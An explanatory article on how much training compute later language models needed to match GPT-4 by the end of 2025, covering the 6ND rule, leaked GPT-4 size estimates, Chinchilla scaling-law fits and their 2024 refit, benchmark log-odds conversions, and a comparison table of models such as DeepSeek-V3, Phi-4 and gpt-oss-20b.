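# Matching GPT-4 with simpler models: compute efficiency gains to the end of 2025 and how they are forecast

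## GPT-4 as a yardstick and how a compute efficiency gain is measured

GPT-4 is a large language model, a program that writes by predicting one piece of text after another. The American company OpenAI released it in March 2023, when it was the strongest model available to the public and probably the most expensive anyone had trained. Forecasters asked whether anyone would match it before 2026 with a model that was smaller, cheaper to train or built on a different design, and how far improved methods would reduce the computation needed to do so. Both answers depend on facts about GPT-4 that OpenAI did not publish, so they have wide margins of error.

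### What OpenAI disclosed

*GPT-4 Technical Report* (Achiam, Adler and colleagues, 2023) gave the model's scores on standard tests and few other details. GPT-4 scored 86.4% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across 57 subjects, and 92.0% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems. It scored 67.0% on HumanEval, where a model writes short programs that must pass automatic checks, and passed a simulated bar exam with a score around the top 10% of test takers. Some of these results warrant caution, because OpenAI had included part of GSM8K's training questions in GPT-4's training text. OpenAI also acknowledged in its announcement that the model had seen a minority of the exam problems during training, though it thought the results were representative. It did not disclose the model's size, architecture or training compute, citing competition and safety.

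The name "GPT-4" also covers several models. *ChatGLM* (2024), a technical report on the Chinese model GLM-4, compares the original with two later versions that OpenAI sold as GPT-4 Turbo. On MATH, a set of competition problems, the original scored 52.9, the November 2023 Turbo 64.3 and the April 2024 Turbo 73.4. On MMLU their scores barely differed, at 86.4, 84.7 and 86.7. So how hard it is to be "as good as GPT-4" depends on the version and the test. The sensible standard is to score at least as high as the original March 2023 model on every benchmark in a named set. Whether GLM-4 meets that standard depends on whether the set includes MMLU, where it reached only 96.3% of the original's accuracy. It beat the original on the other benchmarks in the comparison.

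### Parameters, tokens and the 6ND rule

A language model consists mostly of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Its training text is split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. It would be zero for a perfect predictor and ln 2, about 0.69, for a model that always gave the right token a probability of one half. Training lowers the loss, and researchers fit formulas called scaling laws to how it falls as models grow.

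The usual way to count the work of training is the rule

C = 6ND,

where N is the number of parameters, D the number of training tokens and C the training compute in floating-point operations (FLOP), single additions or multiplications. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the documentation for a database of models that the research organisation Epoch AI maintains, shows where the six comes from. When a token passes forward through the network, each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition, so 2 FLOP. The backward pass, which works out how to change each parameter, costs about twice as much again, so 4 more. A model with 10 billion parameters and 1 trillion training tokens therefore takes 6 × 10^10 × 10^12 = 6 × 10^22 FLOP, or 6e22 in the shorthand of the field.

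A mixture-of-experts network contains many parallel blocks ("experts") and sends each token through only a few of them. For these models, N in the formula is the number of active parameters, the ones a token passes through, which can be a small share of the total.

If the developer publishes neither N nor D, an outsider can estimate training compute by multiplying the number of chips, the training time, each chip's peak speed and the fraction of that speed the run achieved, which is typically 30 to 50% for large runs. Epoch AI's worked example is ImageGPT, an OpenAI image model from 2020. Training it took the equivalent of about 2,500 days on a single V100 chip, which has a peak speed of 1.25e14 FLOP per second. At 30% utilisation, that comes to 8.1e21 FLOP.

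### How much compute GPT-4 took

Epoch AI's list of models above 1e25 FLOP gives GPT-4's training compute as 2.1e25 FLOP, estimated by the hardware method from secondhand reports, and marks the figure "Low-precision". Epoch AI's documentation also names GPT-4 as an example of its "Speculative" class, which has a nominal 90% interval of a factor of 31 either way. Taken literally, that is a range of about 7e23 to 6.5e26 FLOP. The true uncertainty about compute is probably much smaller, partly because the label reflects whichever of compute, parameters and dataset size is least certain, and partly because there is a rough cross-check on the compute estimate.

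The check uses leaks about GPT-4's size. In March 2023 the news site Semafor reported that the model had 1 trillion parameters. Thompson (2023) quotes that figure but settles on 1.76 trillion. In June the programmer George Hotz described the model as having eight experts of 220 billion parameters each. A month later Patel and Wong (2023), in *GPT-4 Architecture, Infrastructure, Training Dataset, Costs, Vision, MoE*, wrote that it was sparse and had more than a trillion parameters. The Decoder's *GPT-4 architecture, datasets, costs and more leaked* (2023) summarised details leaked from their paid report: about 1.8 trillion parameters in total, 16 experts of about 111 billion each, two of them active for any token, and 13 trillion training tokens. In 2024 Nvidia's chief executive mentioned a 1.8-trillion-parameter "GPT-MoE" on stage, which many people took for GPT-4, according to Windows Report's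 *The 1.8T (trillion) parameters GPT-MoE might be GPT-4* (2024). None of these reports is confirmation from OpenAI.

Applying the rule to the leaked numbers gives 6 × 222 billion × 13 trillion, or about 1.7e25 FLOP, for the two active experts alone. The parts of the network that every token passes through would add to this, bringing the total close to Epoch AI's 2.1e25. The agreement is only somewhat reassuring, because the reports about chips and the reports about architecture may well come from the same few people. The earlier rumour implies nearly the same total size but more compute. If two of eight 220-billion-parameter experts handled each token, the active parameter count would double and the estimate would rise to 3.4e25.

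An error in the estimate of GPT-4's training compute also affects any comparison based on it, such as "this model needed a tenth of GPT-4's compute". For example, the AI company Inflection said that its Inflection-2.5 model used 40% of GPT-4's compute. By Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4, that would be 8.4e24 FLOP, but Epoch AI recorded 1e25 FLOP because the weaker Inflection-2 had already used that much.

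GPT-4's estimated training compute, about 2e25 FLOP, has become a common unit for measuring compute. Lee (2025), in *Today’s largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, estimated in December 2025 that one site could complete more than 20 such runs in a month. Repeating GPT-4's training run was therefore well within reach of the richest developers by the end of 2025, and the open question was how little compute would be enough to match the model.

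### Three senses of "simpler"

A model can be simpler than GPT-4 because it has fewer parameters, took less compute to train, or has a plainer or different architecture. People conflate these meanings, but a model is often simpler in one sense and not in another.

Meta's Llama 3.1 405B is a dense model, meaning that every token passes through the whole network. This is a simpler design than the mixture of experts described in leaks about GPT-4, and Llama's 405 billion parameters are less than a quarter of the 1.8 trillion attributed to GPT-4. But Epoch AI estimates Llama's training compute at 3.8e25 FLOP, nearly twice its estimate for GPT-4. If the leaks are right, Llama also has more active parameters than GPT-4 did, despite having fewer in total.

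Mistral Large 2, a dense model from the French company Mistral, has 123 billion parameters, about a fifteenth of the original GPT-4's total. Erdil (2024), in *Frontier language models have become much smaller*, counted it among the open models whose overall benchmark results beat the original GPT-4's. But Epoch AI roughly estimates its training compute at 2.1e25 FLOP, the same as GPT-4's.

The 6ND rule shows how this can happen, since halving the parameters and doubling the tokens leaves training compute unchanged. Erdil suggests that developers made this trade for commercial reasons. Demand for AI products jumped after GPT-4, and the cost of running a model depends on its size, not on how many tokens it was trained on. Developers therefore saved money overall by training small models for longer than would be best if training were the only expense.

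A model can also need less compute because its design is more intricate. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (January 2025), Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, credited the low training cost of the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 to engineering, including better handling of the memory a model keeps of earlier tokens and a mixture of experts pushed further than before. A model that dropped the transformer, the architecture behind nearly all current language models, would be "different" in the third sense even if it were larger and more expensive than GPT-4.

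Training compute is the sense that allows a common measure, and most estimates of progress use it.

### The gain as a shift of the curve

Take one method of training and plot performance against training compute, with compute on a logarithmic axis. The curve rises: more compute, better results. Now improve the method, say by filtering the training text. The same performance arrives at less compute, so the whole curve moves to the left, and Epoch AI, in a newsletter post on software progress, calls the size of that move the compute efficiency gain. For a performance level P,

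gain = (compute the old method needs to reach P) / (compute the new method needs to reach P).

Amodei calls a compute efficiency gain a "compute multiplier" and explains it in dollars. With a 2× multiplier, a result that used to cost $10 million costs $5 million. He says the leading companies regularly find small multipliers of about 1.2×, sometimes medium ones of about 2×, and occasionally one of about 10×. Better chips also lower the dollar cost, so counting FLOP is a cleaner way to judge methods.

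Effective compute is the amount of compute the old method would have needed to do equally well. It equals the compute actually spent multiplied by the efficiency gain. If the old method takes 2.1e25 FLOP to reach GPT-4 level, a twofold gain cuts this to 1.05e25 FLOP, and a further threefold gain cuts it to 3.5e24 FLOP. The gains multiply, so together they make a sixfold gain. A developer who spends the full 2.1e25 FLOP with both improvements has an effective compute of 1.26e26 FLOP and gets a better model than GPT-4.

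In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, Hernandez and Brown (2020) measured how much compute later designs needed to match the accuracy of AlexNet, an image recognition network from 2012. EfficientNet, from 2019, needed 44 times less, because it made 22 times fewer passes through the training images and used half the computation per pass. GoogLeNet, an earlier design, made about 11 times fewer passes than AlexNet, but each pass took more than twice as much computation, so it needed only 4.3 times less compute overall.

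Multiplying separate gains is safe when the second improvement was measured on top of the first. Multiplying numbers from different papers is much less safe, because two improvements may fix the same weakness, in which case the second adds little. Hernandez and Brown also warn that gains can combine in ways that are hard to predict. Their headline figure of 44× was itself sensitive to small choices. AlexNet was trained for 90 passes over its data but had almost reached its final accuracy after 62, and if training had stopped there, the figure would have been 30×. That estimate relied on open code and known compute, neither of which is available for GPT-4.

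The definition also assumes that the old and new curves are parallel, so that one number describes the gain at every level of compute. If the new curve is steeper, the gain depends on how much compute is used, as explained in Epoch AI's post.

### Catch-up progress and frontier progress

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) separates two effects of the shift in the curve. The access effect lets more developers afford a given level of performance, and the performance effect raises the performance that any given budget buys. In the paper's illustration, the biggest spender reaches a new capability first. A developer with a moderate budget reaches it after further efficiency gains, by which time the same gains have also improved the biggest spender's performance.

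Rates of progress divide similarly into catch-up and frontier progress. Catch-up progress is the fall over time in the compute needed to match what a model can already do. The AlexNet study measured this fairly directly, by comparing the compute used by successive models at the same level of performance. Frontier progress is the part of the improvement in the best models that comes from better methods rather than more compute. Measuring it requires a counterfactual. In defining effective compute, Hernandez and Brown imagined researchers scaling up the models of 2012, with more data and some tuning but no new ideas, until they matched those of 2018. Nobody ran that experiment, so researchers have to extrapolate.

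The two rates may differ. Hernandez and Brown thought their 44× figure understated overall progress, because the first system to reach a capability may already represent a compute saving of 100× or more over its predecessors, which later comparisons leave out. The gap could also go the other way, because a developer trying to match GPT-4 in 2025 knew it was possible and could train on text written by stronger models.

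The GPT-4 question is about catch-up, meaning how little compute a model would need by the end of 2025 to match the level GPT-4 had reached in March 2023. An estimate of frontier progress is relevant, but applying it to catch-up requires a further argument.

### Yearly factors and halving times

Some researchers state the rate as a factor per year, others as the time in which the required compute halves. For a yearly factor g, the halving time in months is 12 × ln 2 / ln g. A rate of 3× a year gives 12 × 0.693 / 1.099, or about 7.6 months. The 16-month halving time that Hernandez and Brown found for matching AlexNet's accuracy is equivalent to about 1.68× a year.

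About 2.8 years passed between GPT-4's release and the end of 2025. The last column below is calculated from a starting point of 2.1e25 FLOP, assuming the rate stayed constant over that period.

| Yearly factor | Halving time | Total reduction over 2.8 years | Compute for GPT-4 level at the end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.68× | 16 months | about 4× | 4.9e24 FLOP |
| 3× | 7.6 months | about 22× | 9.7e23 FLOP |
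| 10× | 3.6 months | about 630× | 3.3e22 FLOP |

The top and bottom rows differ by a factor of about 150. The conflicting rumours about the size of GPT-4's experts make its training compute uncertain by only a factor of two.

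## Predicting a large model's performance from smaller training runs

To test an idea for a model of GPT-4's size, developers train a series of small models, fit a curve to their losses and extend it to the larger size. Forecasting that a model trained with less compute will match GPT-4 means extending two such curves, one for the old training method and one for the new, and comparing them. Small errors in either curve can lead to large errors in the forecast, and the published constants for the best-known curve in the field contained a mistake that went uncorrected for two years.

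### The Kaplan and Chinchilla laws

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained transformers ranging from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion. They found that the loss fell as a power of the number of parameters, of the amount of text and of compute. For compute the law was

L = (C_c / C)^0.050,

where C_c is a fitted constant. Ten times more compute multiplies the loss by 10^-0.05, or about 0.89. The best number of parameters grew as C^0.73, so a developer with ten times more compute should make the model about 5.4 times larger and train it on only 1.9 times more text. The field followed this advice. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and DeepMind's Gopher 280 billion, yet both trained on about 300 billion tokens.

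Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, reached a different answer after training more than 400 models of up to 16 billion parameters. In one of their three analyses, they fixed nine compute budgets and trained models of many sizes on each. At a fixed budget, larger models are trained on less text, and the loss was lowest at an intermediate size. That size grew predictably with the budget, which implied that parameters and training tokens should rise in equal proportion, by about 3.2 times each for ten times more compute. To test this, they trained Chinchilla with the same compute as Gopher but a quarter of the parameters and more than four times the training text. Chinchilla scored 67.5% on the MMLU exam, over seven points higher than Gopher.

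Two years later, Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024) explained the disagreement in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*. They reproduced the Kaplan result and then changed one thing at a time, using over 900 training runs. On one of their two datasets, the exponent for model size started at 0.84. It fell to 0.71 when they counted the computation in the network's last layer, which is a large share of the total in tiny models, and then to 0.60 when they shortened the warm-up, the opening stretch of training in which the size of each adjustment rises from zero. Tuning the optimiser separately for each model size brought it to 0.50, the Chinchilla value. Each fault distorted the results most in the smallest models, which tilted the fitted curve.

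### From a loss difference to a compute multiplier

The formula that forecasters mostly use comes from the third Chinchilla analysis:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β.

E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because text is partly unpredictable. The second term is the loss added by having only N parameters, and the third is the loss added by training on only D tokens. Their sum is the reducible loss. Hoffmann and colleagues reported E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28, with loss measured in nats (natural-logarithm units) per token.

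Suppose the budget C = 6ND is fixed. Making the model 1% larger means training it on about 1% less text. The parameter penalty shrinks by α percent of itself and the data penalty grows by β percent of itself. At the best split these changes cancel:

αA/N^α = βB/D^β.

The two penalties therefore stay in a fixed ratio as the budget grows, and must fall at the same rate. If N grows as C^a, then D grows as C^(1−a), and equal rates require αa = β(1−a). That gives a = β/(α+β), and so

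reducible loss ∝ C^(−αβ/(α+β)).

With the printed constants the exponent is 0.34 × 0.28 / 0.62, or about 0.154. Ten times less compute multiplies the reducible loss by 10^0.154, a rise of about 42%. Now run the calculation the other way. Suppose a new method cuts the reducible loss by a fraction x at the same compute. The old method would have needed more compute to do as well, by a factor of

multiplier = (1 − x)^(−1/0.154).

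Cutting the reducible loss by 5% has the same effect as using about 1.4 times as much compute. To match GPT-4's loss with a tenth of the compute, a method would have to cut the reducible loss at the smaller budget by about 30%.

The published constants were faulty. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) recovered 240 of the original data points from the position and colour of dots in a published chart, refitted the formula, and found that the published constants fit the points badly. Rounding caused part of the error. The original fit had β = 0.2849, and rounding it to 0.28 inflates the data penalty by about 13% for a typical dataset of 100 billion tokens. The rest came from the fitting program, which stopped before it reached the best fit, as the Chinchilla team confirmed. Stopping early also produced error bars so narrow that they would have required about 600,000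 training runs.

The table compares the three sets of constants, with the formula applied to Epoch AI's estimate of GPT-4's compute, 2.1e25 FLOP.

| | Printed in 2022 | 2022 fit, unrounded | 2024 refit |
|---|---|---|---|
| E | 1.69 | 1.6934 | 1.8172 |
| A and α | 406.4 and 0.34 | 406.4 and 0.3392 | 482.01 and 0.3478 |
| B and β | 410.7 and 0.28 | 410.7 and 0.2849 | 2085.43 and 0.3658 |
| Compute exponent | 0.154 | 0.155 | 0.178 |
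| Rise in reducible loss with a tenth of the compute | 42% | 43% | 51% |
| Multiplier for a 5% cut in reducible loss | 1.40× | 1.39× | 1.33× |
| Best model size at 2.1e25 FLOP | 163 billion | 208 billion | 457 billion |
| Best number of tokens at 2.1e25 FLOP | 21 trillion | 17 trillion | 7.7 trillion |
| Reducible loss at 2.1e25 FLOP | 0.139 | 0.129 | 0.083 |
| Multiplier for a cut of 0.01 nats at 2.1e25 FLOP | 1.6× | 1.7× | 2.1× |

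The refit slightly lowers the compute multiplier for a 5% cut in reducible loss, from 1.40× to 1.33×, because the curve is steeper. But researchers report losses in nats, and the refit raises the multiplier for a cut of a fixed number of nats from 1.6× to 2.1×. The refit has a higher floor E, which leaves less reducible loss at GPT-4's scale, so the same cut in nats is a larger share of it.

It also matters a great deal whether a percentage refers to total or reducible loss. By the printed constants, cutting total loss by 5% at GPT-4's scale would take more than a thousand times as much compute. By the refit, no amount of compute would be enough, because the cut is larger than all the remaining reducible loss. Under the Kaplan law, which has no floor, the same cut would take only 2.8 times as much. Besiroglu and colleagues give E a standard error of 0.03, which is more than a third of the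 reducible loss their fit predicts for a model with GPT-4's compute. A small loss difference at that scale is therefore probably not enough to support a precise compute multiplier.

The advice on how to split a compute budget between parameters and training text has held up better. The refit implies about 20 tokens per parameter at Chinchilla's scale, which agrees with the other two original analyses, whereas the faulty constants implied about 70. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) varied the original analysis in several ways and also found the advice robust. This helps someone planning a training run more than it helps a forecaster, who also needs the height and slope of the loss curve.

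Predictions also become less reliable the further they extend beyond the fitted runs. The largest fixed budget in the valley experiments was 3e21 FLOP, about one 7,000th of GPT-4's training compute. Even within that range, Hoffmann and colleagues saw the frontier bend slightly, so lines fitted to the smallest, middle and largest runs gave different extrapolations. *Skaling* (2026) compared the Chinchilla formula with a rival on several sets of runs. The Chinchilla formula explained over 99% of the variation in the fullest sets, yet its error on the farthest extrapolations was three to six times its error inside the fitted range. The rival reduced the error on those extrapolations from 9.82 to 1.57 in one version of the data, but only from 2.46 to 2.32 in another. A close fit to small runs is therefore little help in choosing a formula to predict the performance of much larger ones.

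### What OpenAI predicted about GPT-4

OpenAI had the advantage of controlling every run in the series. Achiam and colleagues fitted the formula

L(C) = aC^b + c,

where c is the irreducible part, to models trained in the same way as GPT-4 on at most a ten-thousandth of its compute. They made the prediction shortly after the big run started and used none of its partial results. The test text was OpenAI's own internal code, which was not in the training set, and GPT-4's final loss landed close to the curve. By Epoch AI's estimate, the small runs used no more than about 2e21 FLOP each.

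They also tried to predict something closer to usefulness, the pass rate on HumanEval's programming problems, from models with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute. They used the relation

−mean of log(pass rate) = αC^(−k),

in which α and k are new constants, unrelated to the ones above. The logarithm has consequences. A problem that a small model never solves has a log pass rate of minus infinity, so the method works only for problems that every model in the series solves at least once, given enough attempts. And averaging logarithms gives a geometric mean, so the predicted quantity was not the ordinary HumanEval score that OpenAI reported.

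OpenAI left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by how well smaller models did on them. It registered its predictions before training finished. The published chart covers the third-easiest group, where the prediction was very accurate. Predictions for four of the other groups were almost as accurate. Surprisingly, GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group, so the trend can fail on easy problems as well as hard ones.

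Other abilities could not be predicted from smaller models. One example is Hindsight Neglect, a task about judging whether a bet was worth taking, regardless of its outcome. Among smaller models, performance on this task got worse as model size increased. A forecaster extending that trend would have expected GPT-4 to do badly, but it did well.

This is good evidence that one training method, run carefully at many sizes, follows a smooth curve across four orders of magnitude. But it is a single case from a company that chose what to publish and gave a chart instead of a numerical error. The evidence also covers only that method's curve. To predict how much compute a different method would need to match GPT-4, a developer would fit a curve to the new method's small runs and find where it reaches GPT-4's loss. Outsiders cannot do this directly because GPT-4's published loss was measured on private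 text, so they have to work from benchmark scores.

### From loss to benchmark scores

A benchmark score cannot fall much below the rate for guessing or rise above 100%. Plotted against the logarithm of compute, it usually traces an S: flat while the model is guessing, steep in the middle and flat again near the top. The standard way to straighten the S is to replace the score y with its log-odds, ln(y/(1−y)), and fit a straight line:

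ln(y/(1−y)) = w × log C + b.

*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) fitted a line of this kind to the scores of 809 models on MMLU-Pro, a successor to MMLU. The models were released between October 2022 and March 2025. Ten times more compute raised the log-odds of a right answer by 0.79, which multiplies the odds by about 2.2. A model that scored 10% would rise to about 20%, one at 50% to 69%, and one at 90% to 95%.

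The same arithmetic converts a gap in scores into a compute multiplier, which depends heavily on where the gap lies. By this line, improving from 50% to 55% corresponds to about 1.8× the compute, while improving from 90% to 95% corresponds to nearly 9×. Near the ceiling, a few flawed questions or leaked test answers could therefore produce what looks like a large efficiency gain. This affects comparisons with GPT-4, whose MMLU and GSM8K scores lie on the flat upper part of the S-curve.

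Real models also scatter widely around the line. In the regression by Mertens and colleagues, compute accounted for about a third of the variation in scores. Even after they allowed for developer and release period, a model at the 10th percentile of efficiency would need 41 times more compute to match one at the 90th percentile. If the scatter is symmetrical, then where the line gives 50%, one model in ten would score below about 35% and one in ten above about 65%. The regression describes models that already exist, so it does not show how well anyone could have forecast their scores. It also uses the same slope for all developers, so any efficiency difference it finds is necessarily the same multiple at every level of compute.

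Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, found a way to reduce the scatter. They collected the scores of 77 public models from 21 families, where a family is one developer's recipe trained at several sizes. Three weighted averages of these scores accounted for about 97% of the differences between models, and the first alone, a sort of general ability, accounted for nearly 80%. Within each family, this general ability rose linearly with the logarithm of compute. The height and slope of the line varied between families, reflecting how well each turned compute into ability.

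A forecaster can then predict performance on a hard task in two steps. They first estimate a model's general ability from its compute, using the trend within its family, and then estimate its performance on the task from that ability, using models from all families. The second step therefore has far more data than any single family could provide. Ruan and colleagues also convert each model's ability into the compute that Meta's Llama 2 family would have needed to reach it, which is effective compute with Llama 2 as the reference method.

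The researchers tested their curves on stronger models that they had left out of the fitting. For most tasks, they fitted the curves to 47 models trained with no more compute than the smallest Llama 2 (8.4e22 FLOP) and predicted the performance of 30 larger ones. Some of the tasks had earlier been called "emergent" because small models failed at them and large ones abruptly succeeded. With enough models plotted, the jump appeared as a steep but smooth S-curve, which the ability measures predicted much better than raw compute did. The researchers also published their fitted curves in May 2024 and checked them that September against 20 models released later, including Llama 3.1 405B. The predictions on the emergent tasks remained accurate.

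Curves fitted only to weaker models accurately predicted GPT-4's score on agent tasks, in which a model takes many steps to reach a goal. The inputs were GPT-4's own scores on simpler benchmarks, so the prediction could not have been made before GPT-4 existed. The test was also small, with only GPT-4 left out of the fitting on one agent benchmark and only GPT-4 and Claude 2 on the other.

So the second step, from general ability to a particular task, looks fairly dependable. The first step is less dependable for a new method, because the method starts a new family, and no one knows the height or slope of that family's line until someone trains several models with the method.

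### Extending a comparison of two designs to GPT-4's scale

Suppose a laboratory wants to know whether a new design would match GPT-4 with less compute. It trains both designs at several small compute budgets, with the best settings for each, and measures the loss on the same held-out text using the same tokeniser. Kaplan and colleagues point out that the numbers in a scaling law depend on the tokeniser, so losses from different tokenisers are not comparable. The laboratory then subtracts the irreducible loss and plots the remainder against compute on logarithmic axes. Each design gives a roughly straight line, and the horizontal distance between the lines is the efficiency gain.

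Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, define the gain as a function f(C): the new method, with compute C/f(C), does as well as the old method with C. Write the old line as aC^(−p) and the new one as bC^(−q). Setting the two losses equal and solving gives

f(C) = (a/b)^(1/q) × C^(1 − p/q).

If the lines are parallel, p equals q, so the last factor is 1 and the gain is the same at every compute budget. A laboratory could then measure the gain on small models and apply it to GPT-4 unchanged. If the new line is steeper, the gain grows as a power of compute, so a modest gain in small models becomes a large one in big models. If the new line is shallower, the gain shrinks as compute increases, and beyond some budget the new design is worse than the old one.

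In a hypothetical example, two designs are compared at 1e19 FLOP, where the new one is twice as efficient and the old design's line has a slope of 0.15. GPT-4 used about two million times that compute.

| Slope of the new line | Gain at 1e19 FLOP | Gain at 2.1e25 FLOP | Compute to match the old design at 2.1e25 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.14 | 2× | 0.7× | 3.0e25 |
| 0.15 | 2× | 2× | 1.05e25 |
| 0.16 | 2× | 5× | 4.2e24 |

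A change of 0.01 in one slope determines whether the design saves four fifths of the compute or wastes it. Measuring a slope that finely is hard because, between 1e17 and 1e19 FLOP, lines with slopes of 0.15 and 0.16 come to differ by less than 5% of the reducible loss. By the refitted Chinchilla constants, that gap is about 0.05 nats at 1e19 FLOP. Kaplan and colleagues put the variation between runs that differ only in their random starting point at roughly 0.02 nats, so the gap is detectable, but a couple of runs per design will not establish it. Extending the range of budgets helps more than repeating the small runs, but takes much more compute.

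Porian and colleagues found that shortening the warm-up and tuning the optimiser each lowered the loss by up to 0.5 nats in their smallest runs and by almost nothing in their largest. If a new design is tuned more carefully than the old one, it will therefore look better in small models even if the design itself makes no difference.

If a new design has a steeper line, there should be some reason why extra scale favours it. For transformers, the use of longer context may explain a steeper line than that of LSTMs, an older type of network that reads text one token at a time. Kaplan and colleagues found that LSTMs did as well as transformers on tokens near the start of a passage but fell behind on later ones, so the transformer's advantage lay in using long stretches of earlier text. A test on short passages would have missed this advantage. Gundlach and colleagues later found different slopes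 for the two designs, though in models of under 30 million parameters.

When evidence is thin, the cautious choice is to assume parallel scaling lines, meaning that the efficiency gain is the same at every scale. Most published estimates of yearly progress assume this. For GPT-4, the true gain could be larger or smaller than assumed, because the small experiments use far less than 2e25 FLOP.

### How an unfinished learning-rate schedule can fake a gain

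The learning rate sets how far each training step moves the parameters. Most developers lower it over the course of a run, often along a cosine curve that reaches a small value on the last planned step. The parameters keep overshooting good values while the rate is high, then settle as it falls, which lowers the loss. The loss midway through such a run is therefore higher than the same model would have reached in a shorter run planned to end at that point.

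A laboratory might train its old design on a learning-rate schedule planned for 100 billion tokens, then train a new design of the same size on a schedule planned for 50 billion and compare their losses at 50 billion tokens. Both models have used the same compute by then, but the new one has finished its schedule and the old one is only halfway through. If the unfinished schedule added 0.05 nats to the old model's loss, the new design would appear about 1.8× more efficient at 1e21 FLOP, by the refitted constants, even if the two designs were identical. If the schedules were swapped, the same mistake could hide a real gain.

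Hoffmann and colleagues found that the final loss was clearly worse when they planned the cosine curve for over 25% more steps than the run would have. They suspected that the same fault had misled the Kaplan group, whose schedule ran to about 130 billion tokens for every model. Porian and colleagues confirmed that, at the budgets that mattered, the learning rate in the Kaplan set-up went through less than 1.5% of its planned decay. But they showed that this was not the main cause of the disagreement between the Kaplan and Chinchilla results. Matching the schedule to each run lowered the exponent for model size only from 0.60 to 0.57, and a constant learning rate with well-tuned settings reproduced the Chinchilla ratio.

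The learning-rate schedule affects the loss much more than it affects the best split between parameters and text. Porian and colleagues found that the benefit of decay grew with compute and seemed to make the loss fall faster. Comparing finished runs of a new design with unfinished runs of an old one could therefore make the new design appear to improve faster with compute, as well as appear better by a constant amount. Extending that trend to GPT-4's scale would enlarge the error. Running a completed schedule for each combination of model and budget avoids this problem. In their experiments, this roughly doubled the compute, from 1.54e20 to 2.99e20 FLOP, because they could no longer use one long run to measure the loss at several budgets.

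## Models that matched GPT-4 with less compute by the end of 2025

GPT-4 had no equal for about a year after its release. Willison (2024), in *8th March 2024*, listed four models in its class, up from none a month earlier: Claude 3 Opus, Gemini 1.5, Mistral Large and Inflection-2.5. Commenting on Inflection's compute claim, he said he had not known that GPT-4's compute was public.

By the end of 2025 the savings were much larger. DeepSeek-V3 beat GPT-4 on standard tests with about a sixth of its compute. gpt-oss-20b, with perhaps a seventieth of GPT-4's compute, came close to it on one exam and scored far higher on harder ones.

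### The models and their scores

The first table compares seven models with Epoch AI's estimate of 2.1e25 FLOP for GPT-4. All the compute figures are estimates, and they vary in quality. DeepSeek-V3's is calculated directly from its published parameter and token counts. For Llama 3.3 70B, Phi-4, Gemma 3 27B and Qwen3-30B-A3B, the table gives a range calculated with the 6ND rule, assuming 10 to 40 trillion training tokens. This allows for both fewer and more tokens than DeepSeek-V3's 14.8 trillion. Yi-Lightning's figure is an outsider's rough estimate.

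The figure for gpt-oss-20b comes from chip time. OpenAI used about 210,000 H100 chip-hours to train the model, and each chip has a peak speed of about 1e15 FLOP per second. At 30 to 50% utilisation, that is 2.3e23 to 3.8e23 FLOP.

| Model | Released | Total parameters | Active parameters | Training FLOP | GPT-4's compute divided by the model's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | March 2023 | 1.8 trillion (leaked) | about 270 billion (inferred) | 2.1e25 | 1 |
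| Yi-Lightning (01.AI) | October 2024 | – | – | about 2e24 | about 10 |
| Llama 3.3 70B (Meta) | December 2024 | 70 billion | 70 billion | 4.2e24 to 1.7e25 | 1.3 to 5 |
| DeepSeek-V3 (DeepSeek) | December 2024 | 671 billion | 37 billion | 3.3e24 | 6.4 |
| Phi-4 (Microsoft) | December 2024 | 15 billion | 15 billion | 9e23 to 3.6e24 | 6 to 23 |
| Gemma 3 27B (Google) | March 2025 | 27 billion | 27 billion | 1.6e24 to 6.5e24 | 3 to 13 |
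| Qwen3-30B-A3B (Alibaba) | April 2025 | 31 billion | 3 billion | 1.8e23 to 7.2e23 | 29 to 117 |
| gpt-oss-20b (OpenAI) | August 2025 | 22 billion | – | 2.3e23 to 3.8e23 | 56 to 93 |

The compute column means little without test scores, but few of the tests that developers reported in 2025 were used to evaluate GPT-4 in 2023. The best comparison comes from Epoch AI, which collected results for models small enough to run on one gaming chip and for the leading models of each period. It includes the June 2023 version of GPT-4. GPQA Diamond is a set of difficult science questions with four possible answers each. On the LMArena website, people compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one, and the votes are used to calculate a chess-style rating.

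| Model | MMLU | GPQA Diamond | MMLU-Pro | LMArena rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 86.4 | 31.0 | – | 1,275 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 88.5 | 59.1 | 75.9 | – |
| Phi-4 | – | 57.5 | 71 | 1,258 |
| Gemma 3 27B | – | 43 | 67 | 1,363 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, reasoning mode | – | 62 | 78 | 1,328 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 85.3 | 62 | 74 | 1,330 |

Every model in the table easily beats GPT-4 on GPQA Diamond. But GPT-4 scored 31%, only six points above random guessing. A model can beat that score without having most of GPT-4's other abilities, especially if it writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers, as Qwen3-30B-A3B and gpt-oss-20b do.

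The other columns are less one-sided. Phi-4 scores nearly twice as high as GPT-4 on GPQA Diamond but has a lower LMArena rating, so people who saw both models' answers would probably have preferred GPT-4's slightly more often. Gpt-oss-20b scores 1.1 points lower than GPT-4 on MMLU, so it fails to match GPT-4 if a match requires doing at least as well on every test in a set that includes MMLU. Even so, few people would choose GPT-4 over it for mathematics or programming.

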